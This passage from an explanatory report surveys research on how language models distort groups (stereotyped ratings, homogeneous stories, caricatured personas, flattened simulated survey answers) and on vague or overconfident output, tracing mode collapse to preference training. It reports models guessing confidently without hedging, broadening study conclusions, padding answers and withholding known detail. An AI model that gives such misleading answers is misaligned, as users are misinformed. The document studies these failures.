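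Claude's d of 2.04 is five times the Korean figure, but this doesn't mean that Claude's view of women is five times as stereotyped as Koreans' view. As Choi and colleagues stress, the human figures come from people describing themselves, while the models judged a stranger. The size of d also depends on the spread of the scores, because d is the gap between two averages divided by how much scores typically vary. If women score 0.4 points higher than men on a five-point scale, d is 0.8 when scores typically vary by 0.5 points, but 2 when they vary by only 0.2. Korean respondents have different personalities, whereas Claude rated the same imaginary candidate 400 times and probably gave similar ratings. A model could therefore match the average human gap exactly and still get a much larger d. There is clearly some gap in Claude's Korean ratings, since all 16 Emotionality statements leaned towards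 women, but its size relative to the human gap is uncertain.

A close match can also be misleading. Syn-Pro, a model built for Japan, had a gap of 0.54 in Japanese, close to the human 0.47. But it exaggerated the difference in sentimentality (0.63 compared with 0.39) and slightly reversed the one in anxiety, and these errors partly cancelled out. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared three models with 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment. How closely a model's answers resembled the human ones was only weakly related to how well it predicted the treatment's effect.

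### When everyone in a group sounds alike

A model can also distort a group by portraying its members as too similar. Psychologists have long found that people tend to see lower-status groups as less varied than dominant ones. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) tested GPT-3.5 for the same pattern, called homogeneity bias. They had the model write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each on African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women, in 13 formats such as stories and biographies. They turned each text into a vector and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of texts from the same prompt.

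Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations, those about Asian Americans by 0.31 and those about Hispanic Americans by 0.18. The pattern held under six other ways of computing the vectors. The difference between women and men was only 0.037 and came mostly from texts about Hispanic Americans. A random pair of texts about African Americans would be more similar than a random pair about White Americans about 60% of the time. A reader of a single story would not notice this difference, so it is a distributional bias in the original sense.

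This may be partly because the minority stories are more often about being in a minority. The two most similar stories about African American men both open "In a world divided by prejudice, he" and describe a compassionate man who overcomes stereotypes. Writers seldom mention that a character is white, so "White American man" may not suggest a stock plot.

Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on six newer models with stories about Black and White men and women. Stories about Black people were more alike than those about White people in five of the models, and stories about women were more alike than those about men, also in five. One model reversed the racial difference, and another reversed the gender difference. In the original study, race mattered far more than gender, but in all three GPT models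 they tested, stories about White women were more alike than stories about Black men.

Lee and Jeon also tested a possible cause. If a model were more certain of each next word when it wrote about Black women, their stories would tend to be more alike. But the models' uncertainty about the next word differed little between groups, and the differences weren't consistent. Stories can be alike even when the next word is uncertain, because different words can lead to the same story. A model may give similar probabilities to "brave", "courageous" and "fearless", but the heroine overcomes prejudice whichever word it picks. They suspect that the cause is the training data or the way models represent groups internally, but their experiment doesn't test either.

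### Caricature

Similarity scores show that a group's stories are alike but not what the stories have in common. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, tested whether the shared element is the group identity. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 kinds of person, and defined a caricature as a text that distinguishes the group from a generic "person" and exaggerates those differences.

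For the first condition, they trained a classifier to tell the group's texts from those of the generic person. For the second, they found words typical of the group when the prompt set no topic, and words typical of the topic when the prompt named no group. The difference between the vectors of these two sets of words gives a direction from "about the topic" to "about the group". If s is a set of texts' average similarity to this direction, the exaggeration score is

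(s of the group on the topic − s of the generic person on the topic) / (s of the group with no topic − s of the generic person on the topic)

A score of 0 means the texts stick to the topic as much as the generic person's do, and a score of 1 means they read as if no topic had been given. If the three values of s were 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, the score would be 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. When the topic was computers and electronics, for example, GPT-4's generic person wrote about electronics, while its nonbinary person wrote about identity and activism.

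In the forum comments, caricature scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people. Broad topics such as "health" produced more caricature than specific ones, probably because a vague prompt gives the model less to write about besides the identity. Women had low scores, but the texts still contained stereotypes. For example, the women GPT-4 simulated were pleased with their new vacuum cleaners. Cheng and colleagues point out that their measure can miss such stereotypes. It also has no human baseline, so it can't show how much of a difference between, say, conservatives and liberals is real.

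Newer models have similar problems. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models describe themselves as members of 15 groups. Descriptions by nonbinary characters were the least varied, and those by Middle Eastern and Hispanic characters were less varied than those by characters of other ethnic groups. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts by Hispanic characters were not, compared with at most 0.8% for any other ethnic group. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 portrayed the groups better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which is another reason not to expect size alone to solve the problem.

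### Flatter than real people

A model that gives similar answers for a group is accurate if real people in that group also give similar answers. To test this, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models with 3,200 American participants across 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability, in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. The questions included "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" and others on politics and on whether a message was offensive. For each identity and question, they collected 100 answers from people and 100 from each of four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored.

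The models' answers were less varied than people's on every question and on nearly all of the four measures of variety. When the answers were sorted into five categories, such as degrees of hardship, those from the two GPT models typically fell into only three. This comparison is a little unfair, because participants classified their own answers while GPT-3.5 classified the models', and it may have missed distinctions that a writer would draw. But the models' answers were also less varied on measures that directly compared wording or meaning.

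The models also tended to answer more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. Wang and colleagues asked some participants to answer as members of a group they didn't belong to, then checked whether the models' answers were closer to these imitations or to the group's own answers. On the question about life in America, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models) for White people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for nonbinary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. A blind person with views on immigration has little reason to mention blindness, so text that mentions it is often by someone else. Consistent with this explanation, answers for Black men and women often became more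 like the group's own when the prompt gave a typical name instead of stating the person's race.

Cross-entropy penalises a model for exaggerating the frequencies in its training text, so it is doubtful that it causes the loss of variety in how models portray a group. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to cross-entropy because they believe it rewards a model for producing the most likely answer. The training text may lack variety where people outside the group wrote most of it, and later training may remove more. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) also reports reduced variation among simulated survey respondents, but cautions that this doesn't show that preference training is the cause.

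The models' portrayal of nonbinary people shows how this flattening can be both generic output and a group skew. The models repeatedly described the difficulty of having others ignore one's pronouns, while some of the real participants used two sets of pronouns or wrote about who "qualifies" as nonbinary. The models' answer isn't false, but it is generic because it would fit almost any nonbinary person and captures little about the one the model is supposed to be. The flattening becomes a group skew when a model does it more to some groups than to others, as in the homogeneity tests. A model that flattened every group equally would have no group skew in this respect, but it would still be a poor substitute for people. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* similarly treats stereotyping as a form of sameness.

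### Simulated surveys

Companies and researchers increasingly use models as substitutes for survey respondents, which has led to larger comparisons between models and people. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared models' answers with those from a US election survey. In 40% of the survey's demographic subgroups, more than 95% of people gave the same answer on abortion. That share of subgroups is surprisingly high for such a divisive question, perhaps because some subgroups contained very few people. In the answers of GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, 80% of the subgroups were this uniform.

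Some of this may come from how researchers collect the answers. *Necessary for What?* (2026) warns that taking one answer per simulated respondent can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous. If researchers always take the most likely answer, a 70% majority becomes 100%, just as greedy decoding made every nurse a woman.

In the broadest comparison so far, *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models generate data for seven social surveys and compared five types of statistical pattern with the real results. The models had clear limitations when the prompts contained little information about each respondent. Preliminary tests showed that training on data from the field could significantly improve the match.

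A model can give a realistic mix of answers to each survey question and still make individual people's opinions too consistent with one another, which checking each question separately would miss. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. The simulated people's opinions were much more tightly connected than those of real people. A real voter might support gun control, oppose abortion and distrust scientists, but a simulated voter is more likely to hold all the opinions expected of their group.

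### When a correction goes too far

A model can avoid an old stereotype and still reduce a person to an identity. Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to suggest jobs for people described by combinations of race, gender, religion and sexuality. Human annotators labelled 11,964 answers, counting an answer as biased if the job matched some part of the person's identity. They found only 33% of the answers unbiased.

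The most common type of bias was what the researchers call "diversity", which covers suggestions of jobs such as diversity consultant or campaigner. Annotators found it in 40% of answers about Black people, 21% of answers about white people and 14% of answers to prompts that didn't mention race. For white men, GPT-3.5 suggested a wide range of jobs, including executive, software engineer, farmer and chef. For Black trans women, it mostly suggested LGBTQ advocacy, diversity training, social work and HIV prevention, and only a few jobs unrelated to identity, such as teacher or chef. These suggestions aren't insulting, but they would be little help to a Black trans woman who is good at accounting.

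Another 15% of the answers avoided stereotypes by saying nothing specific. One described a Muslim trans woman as "well suited to work as anything". This may be the clearest link between group bias and vagueness, since an answer that would fit anybody was the safest one to give about a group.

Kotek and colleagues suggest that attempts to suppress harmful answers caused the emphasis on diversity. That is plausible, but they tested only the finished assistant. Much of what people write about Black trans women concerns activism and discrimination, so a base model might make the same suggestions. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would help settle the question. Also, only one person annotated each answer, and deciding whether "social worker" reflects someone's identity is partly subjective.

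Results from the test with children's sentences hint that such effects can change between model versions. In 2024, Fulgu and Capraro found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o assigned masculine sentences to girls far more often than feminine sentences to boys, which they attributed to post-training. GPT-5.5 did not show this imbalance in the 2026 audit, but in the other test it had one of the largest gaps between its responses to violence against women and violence against men.

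## Why can the likeliest answer be a vague one?

Around 2015, some chat models answered almost everything with "I don't know". *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) describes one trained on 20 million pairs of film subtitles. Its most likely reply to "What is your name?", "How old are you?" and "What are you doing?" was "I don't know" each time.

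The model had also learned sensible answers, such as "My name is Robert" and "My name is John", but they were lower on its list of candidates. "I don't know" had an average probability of about 40% per token, compared with 21% for "My name is Robert".

### One general reply against thirty specific ones

A general reply fits almost any question, so it gets some probability after nearly every one. Specific replies divide the probability among themselves. After "What's your name?", for example, it is split between different names, such as John and Robert, and between different wordings of the same answer, such as "My name is John" and "My name's John".

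Suppose that after a message, one general reply has a probability of 40% and thirty specific replies have 2% each. The specific replies add up to 60%, so most people who received this message gave a specific answer. But the general reply is 20 times as likely as any other single reply, so a program that always picks the most likely reply will give the vague one every time.

Li and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict likely replies may be wrong for conversation. In this example, though, the model's probabilities could be exactly right, and the problem arises when the program picks a reply. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce a specific reply 60% of the time. If we treat each reply as a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the general reply's share from 40% to 93%.

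In practice, programs choose one token at a time, which can favor the specific replies. If all thirty begin with "My name is", the word "My" has a probability of 60%, so greedy decoding starts with "My" and produces a reply that gives a name.

### Penalising replies that fit everything

Li and colleagues' remedy was to mark down replies that are common whatever the message. They scored each reply as

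log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

The first term is the reply's probability after this message, the second is its probability overall, and λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the message and the reply, the same quantity that linked "nurse" with "she" in the invented corpus. Here is an example with natural logarithms:

| Reply | Probability given the message | Probability overall | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 1 |
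|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.05 | 0.04 | −3.0 | 0.22 |
| A specific reply | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −4.6 | 4.6 |

Without the penalty, "I don't know" ranks first because it is five times as likely as the specific reply. But this message makes "I don't know" only 1.25 times as likely as usual, and the specific reply 100 times as likely as usual. The specific reply therefore ranks first when λ, the penalty's weight, is above about 0.27.

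The penalty also favours nonsense, because nonsense is rare too. If a garbled sentence has a probability of one in a million after the message and one in a billion overall, it scores 6.9, higher than both replies. Li and colleagues got ungrammatical replies, mostly towards the end of long sentences, so they applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest.

In a second method, the ordinary model generated a list of candidate replies, which were generally grammatical. Another model, trained to predict messages from replies, then estimated how likely the actual message was given each candidate. "My name is Robert" strongly suggests one question, whereas "I don't know" could follow almost anything. Candidates that made the actual message more likely moved up the list.

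On Twitter conversations, the second method raised the number of different word pairs from 10.7 to 27.0 per 100 words generated. The replies also overlapped more with what people had written. This comparison somewhat favours the method because the test conversations were chosen partly for being interesting. The number of different word pairs also indicates how varied the replies are, not how informative. When Li and colleagues added another technique for diversity, the wording became more varied but the meaning did not, as with "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

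The model that wrote the replies could already produce the specific answers, so changing how replies were chosen was enough to get them without retraining it.

### Rare text and passages with many continuations

A model's probabilities are not exactly right, and they are worst for rare text. This error is hard to measure in English because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) instead used one model's output as an artificial language, so they could calculate the true probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a sample of that language and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones.

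The new models gave sentences from the language too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. More training data helped at first, but the improvement levelled off well before 30 million sentences. The missing probability had gone to damaged sentences rather than common ones. The researchers made the damaged sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens.

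A passage can also be hard to learn because many different words could come next. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which k tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible. Storing such a passage takes about k times as much capacity as one with a single continuation, because the model has to link it to k tokens. The vector that represents the passage also has to grow in proportion to k.

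Training adds noise as well. Each time the passage occurs, the model sees only one of the k continuations and shifts towards it. In the simplified case, this leaves a permanent error of

(k − 1) / 4k

in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The error is 0 for one continuation, 0.125 for two and almost 0.25 for a hundred.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a small model on artificial text with known probabilities. Among equally frequent passages, the model made larger errors on those with more possible continuations. They found the same pattern in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 when they treated the 13-billion-parameter version's probabilities as the true ones. This evidence is weaker because the larger model also makes errors.

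LeBrun and colleagues found that models learned an artificial language better when it was more varied, which seems to contradict Zucchet and colleagues' result. But Zucchet and colleagues compare equally frequent passages in the same text, while LeBrun and colleagues compare equally probable sentences in different languages. The results could both be right, because a sentence of a given probability is more unusual in a language with little variety.

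Neither study explains vagueness directly. In both, the lost probability went to text that should hardly ever occur, which tends to make a model produce nonsense rather than vague answers. There may be an indirect effect, because developers can suppress nonsense by lowering the temperature, and in the example with thirty specific replies, a lower temperature strongly favours the general reply.

### Wrong but specific

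If likely text were always vague, a model would give a general answer whenever it lacked a specific fact, as people often do. In the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the listener needs but asserts only what they have grounds to believe. So someone who can't remember where in Australia the cyclist Allan Peiper was born might say "Australia".

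In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested whether models do the same. They wrote sentence openings such as "Allan Peiper was born in" and replaced some of the real names with invented ones. For an invented person, no particular town is correct, but the general ending "his hometown" still is. They compared the probabilities of general and specific endings in Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

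The smaller models gave general endings a higher probability, but the larger ones favoured specific endings, even wrong ones. The larger models contained the information needed to avoid this. A simple classifier could use the internal activations of models with more than 2 billion parameters to distinguish real names from invented ones, with an AUROC above 0.9 (a measure of how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A similar classifier could predict whether the coming words would be specific or general.

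Pythia models are base models, so this result doesn't show how an assistant would answer a question. The result does fit the kind of text base models are trained to predict. Hardly anyone writes that a cyclist "was born in his hometown", so pretraining rewards naming a place, whereas "I don't know" is a stock line in films. The likeliest continuation is vague only where people often write the same vague words.

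Assistants also guess when a question lacks a key detail. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail removed. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", which nobody could answer without guessing who the chief was. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in only 34% of the incomplete cases. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the full questions. Only 6% of the answers mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.

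### Hedging

Words such as "might" and "I think" could warn readers that an answer is a guess, but the models in this test seldom used them. Three quarters of their wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones only weakly (AUROC 0.56). Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. Still, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* reviews earlier work with similar results, including a finding that models prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

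One study covered in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were.

A model can also learn to hedge as a matter of style. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested a small base model trained on classical Chinese. It expressed uncertainty in 8.3% of its answers about familiar material but only 3.5% of those about unfamiliar material, the reverse of what a reader would want. The model had picked up polite phrases that classical Chinese writers used, such as "This foolish minister does not know."

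Well-placed hedges help people accept fewer errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which hedges were added to exactly the statements that were wrong. People's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct statements did not change significantly. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty had no significant effect on acceptance.

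### Padding and overgeneralised summaries

An answer can be detailed and still not commit to anything. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared answers from four recent models with answers that users of the programming site Stack Overflow had accepted. The 363 questions were about code for designing computer hardware, and 19 engineers judged the answers. Redundant material, typically several alternative solutions, appeared in 65.7% of the models' answers and 4.4% of the human ones. Padding, such as unnecessary background and summaries, appeared in 69.1% and 5.8%.

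If an engineer asks why a circuit fails and gets five possible causes, each cause may be specific, but the list would fit many other broken circuits, and the engineer still has to find the right cause. Only about half of the models' answers fully covered the accepted solution, but the engineers found the model's answer more readable in 58% of cases and the human one in 35%.

The gap in redundancy is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The engineers could see which answer came from a model, so their expectations may have influenced their judgments. Accepted answers are also chosen by the person who asked, so they aren't typical human answers. And programmers on Stack Overflow can ask follow-up questions in the comments, whereas it makes sense for a model that answers once to cover several possibilities.

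Summaries can also lose detail by broadening a result. A medical paper might report that a treatment helped most of the patients in a trial, and a summary might turn this into "the treatment helps patients". Linguists call such a sentence a generic, because it describes a category without specifying how many of its members it applies to. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for generics in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They also counted results that were broadened by changing the past tense to the present or by turning the result into a recommendation.

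Researchers compared language models' summaries of medical articles with summaries by experts. The odds that a summary contained a broadened conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. This doesn't mean that the models broadened conclusions 4.85 times as often. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had a broadened conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would have one.

Summaries by three versions of Claude were not significantly broader than the original abstracts, while the odds of a broad conclusion were 39 times as high in Llama 3.3 70B's summaries as in the abstracts. Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broadened conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the possibility that models overuse generics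 because they overrate how credible such statements are.

A generic is vague about whom a result applies to, but it is usually a stronger claim than the original, whereas replacing "Victoria" with "Australia" makes a claim weaker and therefore safer. Temperature also had the opposite effect to the one in the example with thirty specific replies. The odds of a broadened conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. When the prompt includes the source text, the likeliest wording may be the one closest to the source.

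### How to score specificity

Researchers can't say whether models are becoming vaguer because they don't have a reliable measure of specificity. The simplest approach is to have another model judge how specific an answer is. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies how rewording a question affects a model's judgments, and it includes several versions of a prompt that asks whether a reply is specific to its conversation. Asking a model can work fairly well if the question is narrow. When Srinivas and colleagues had a model label short sentence endings as specific or general, its labels matched people's 87% of the time.

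Language models can disagree about how specific a text is even when they measure it by counting details. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models the same 1,946 transcripts of company managers answering financial analysts' questions. Each model had to count names, places, dates, sums of money and a few other kinds of detail, then divide the total by the number of words. The resulting scores had an average correlation of only 0.23 between models, compared with 0.85 for ratings of how positive the managers sounded.

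Part of the reason is that the models couldn't count words. Their totals ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice that number. With the correct word counts, the correlation rose to 0.47. The models also disagreed on what counts as a detail, with one finding a median of 12 per transcript and another finding 100. These were inexpensive models from late 2025. Newer ones agreed more closely, though still far from perfectly.

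A third method checks an answer claim by claim. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to questions about natural disasters. For each claim, three judge models decided whether the source documents supported the type of hazard, the location, the timeline and the intensity. The final score is a weighted average, with weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Pairs of human annotators agreed 92% of the time on the hazard but only 52% on the timeline. One answer mentioned "the next 30–50 years", which the sources did not. The humans accepted it as a timeline, one judge model answered no, and another marked the question as not applicable.

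The formula has a more basic weakness, because it leaves out any kind of detail that the answer doesn't mention. An answer that says only that hurricanes can bring down power lines scores a perfect 1, because the hazard it mentions is supported. An answer that also names the right city but adds an unsupported timeline scores 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89, although it contains more supported detail. The score measures whether the details in an answer are supported, so a vague answer can do very well on it.

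In another test from the same study, one that comes closer to measuring vagueness, Shomee and colleagues changed the hazard or the place in a question and checked how much the answer changed. Like the mutual-information score, this test checks whether an answer depends on the question. Gemini 2.5's answers changed less than GPT-4o's, which the researchers attribute to a tendency towards more generic answers. Gemini's answers nevertheless scored higher on one measure of relevance, since a generic answer about hurricanes is still relevant to a question about hurricanes.

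### Uncertainty or withheld knowledge?

Whether a vague answer is a fault depends on what the model has learned, which even a perfect measure of specificity would not show. If a model hasn't learned when a bridge opened, "in the early twentieth century" is a better answer than a made-up year, but if it has learned the year, the same answer leaves out useful information.

Repeated sampling is one way to tell these apart. Suppose we ask for the year ten times and get 1912 five times, 1913 three times and 1921 twice. "In 1912 or 1913" covers eight of the ten answers, and "between 1912 and 1921" covers all of them. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme use this idea to rewrite answers in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025). They start with the most common answer, add similar ones step by step, and have a model write a claim that covers the set at each step. They then use questions with known answers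 to find how broad a claim must be to reach a chosen level of accuracy.

On one account, a claim rules out some of the ways the world could be. A vaguer claim rules out fewer, and a refusal to answer rules out none. A less precise claim such as "in 1912 or 1913" has the advantage of being clear, whereas "possibly 1912" leaves the reader to guess how likely "possibly" is.

However, agreement between samples doesn't prove that a model knows the answer. Olmo 3 named the Monarch all thirty times it was asked for a random butterfly, and a model can repeat a wrong date just as consistently. That's why the check against known answers matters, although it guarantees accuracy only on average and for similar questions.

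How much vagueness is worth accepting depends on the penalty for an error. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) set this penalty explicitly. They split an answer into claims and either keep each claim, replace it with a more general version or delete it. A supported claim earns 1 point if it is kept as written and 0.6 if it is made more general. A deleted claim earns nothing, and any unsupported claim loses 1 point. If a specific claim has a probability p of being supported, keeping it earns 2p − 1 on average. A general version that is certain to be supported earns 0.6, so the specific claim is worth keeping only if p is above 80%.

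They tested several policies on 11,705 claims written by GPT-5.4:

| Policy | Remaining claims that are supported | Detail retained | Average score per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Withhold whole answers when in doubt | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Generalise or delete doubtful claims | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |

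Withholding whole answers was worse than keeping everything, because it threw away too much correct detail. Generalising was only slightly better than deleting, but judging by the figures, the method generalised only about 2% of the claims. The ranking also depends on how claims are scored. If an unsupported claim lost 10 points instead of 1, as it might for a drug dose, keeping everything would come last.

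A smaller test by Huang and colleagues gives an example of withheld knowledge. With fixed thresholds for doubt, their method kept only 59% of the detail, and 99.6% of the remaining claims were supported. With thresholds adjusted to the data, it kept 94% of the detail, and 99.3% of the claims were supported. The fixed thresholds had removed an additional third of the detail while avoiding very few errors.

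Even a model trained to leave out doubtful details often fails to give a completely accurate answer. In *Factuality on Demand* (2026), such a model produced answers containing only verified facts 23.6% of the time at the strictest setting, while the methods it was compared with never did. A system that answered every question with a truism would easily beat that figure. Any test that counts only errors therefore favours vague answers, and can make a weak model look trustworthy because it says so little.

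## Why does training on human preferences favour typical answers?

A model that matched the frequencies in its pretraining text would tell many different jokes, because people do. Chatbots often tell the same few, even at temperature 1, and much of the search for a cause has focused on preference training.

### Where the term "mode collapse" came from

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The base model gave varied answers to the question "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1. Text-davinci-002 gave the vague reply that there is no one answer to this question almost every time, often with a probability above 99% for the next token. When janus asked for a random number from 0 to 100, the base model's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight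 lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

The mode of a distribution is its most likely value. janus borrowed the term "mode collapse" from research on GANs, an older type of image generator that sometimes produces only a few kinds of picture.

The post's original title attributed the collapse to RLHF. Several sources later told janus that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002, so janus changed the title and added a correction. OpenAI had disclosed only that it used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. The observations are still valid, but they don't show that reinforcement learning caused the collapse. The post also includes an example that did involve a reward model. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, told janus that his team had accidentally trained a model too hard to produce positive text, and that its stories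 ended at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, once with SFT alone and once with SFT followed by RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, though a third measure, based on how often they contradicted or implied one another, showed no real difference. Even summaries of different posts became slightly more alike. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the RLHF summaries more highly.

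### The objective and its optimum

RLHF first turns people's choices into a reward r for each answer. The usual method assumes that the difference between two answers' rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the odds are 1.5 and A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's.

Training then looks for the probabilities π that maximise

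average r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer drawn from the model, and π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from after SFT. The KL divergence of π from π_ref is the penalty for moving too far from the reference, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

The best possible π has a simple formula. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y), so the objective equals

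−β × average of [log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

Apart from a constant, the average is itself a KL divergence, between π and a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimum is therefore

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, which is the comparison in the title of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). DPO aims for the same optimum.

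Training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(reward difference / β). This is what the developers want if one answer really is better. But the reward depends on one answer at a time, and no rater sees that the model told the same joke to the last hundred people. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview by the writer Gwern, points out that the loss of variety is visible only across many outputs, while the gain in quality is obvious from the first one.

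### Adding a preference for the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that human ratings contain a bias that training then amplifies. It cites psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. Raters should therefore tend to choose the more familiar of two equally good answers, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias.

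They represent it by splitting the reward into two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

The first part is the answer's real value. The second is a bonus for familiarity, with the base model's log-probability as a stand-in for how familiar the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. (The full formula also has a noise term that is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels out.) Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

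π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r_true(y)/β) × exp(α × log π_ref(y)/β)

The last factor equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If raters have no typicality bias, γ is 1 and equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Any positive bias makes γ larger than 1 and widens the gaps. Suppose there are three equally funny jokes and α is twice β, so that γ is 3:

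| Joke | Probability before training | Cubed | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.125 | 78% |
| B | 30% | 0.027 | 17% |
| C | 20% | 0.008 | 5% |

The chance that two users get the same joke rises from 38% to 64%, although no joke is better than the others. Sampling whole jokes from the original model at a temperature of one third would have the same effect. But training changes the model itself, so users see the effect even at temperature 1.

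We can also write γ as (β + α)/β. The KL penalty favours both typical answers and variety, each with a weight of β. The raters' bias adds α only to the weight on typicality.

### How good is the evidence for typicality bias?

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias mainly with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. The test requires answers of equal value, so Zhang and colleagues found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then checked whether the answer with the higher average log-probability per token also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

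Raters favoured more typical answers. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, both base models, with a standard error of 0.07 each time. When two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, raters judged the more typical one more helpful about 59% of the time (odds of 1.42 to 1.47). Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting statistically for correctness gave slightly lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

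However, one of two equally correct answers may still be clearer, better organised or more complete, which could make it both more helpful and more probable. Log-probability is also an imperfect measure of familiarity, because a base model gives low probability to clumsy or ungrammatical text as well as to original text. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for good writing. A stronger test would use pairs that independent judges had found equal in everything but familiarity. Ideally these would be jokes and stories, where the theory should matter most and correctness means little.

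A second test has the same problem. Across four preference datasets, five smaller base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 52% to 62% of the time. This test didn't control for quality at all. In one dataset, GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so the agreement there isn't direct evidence about people.

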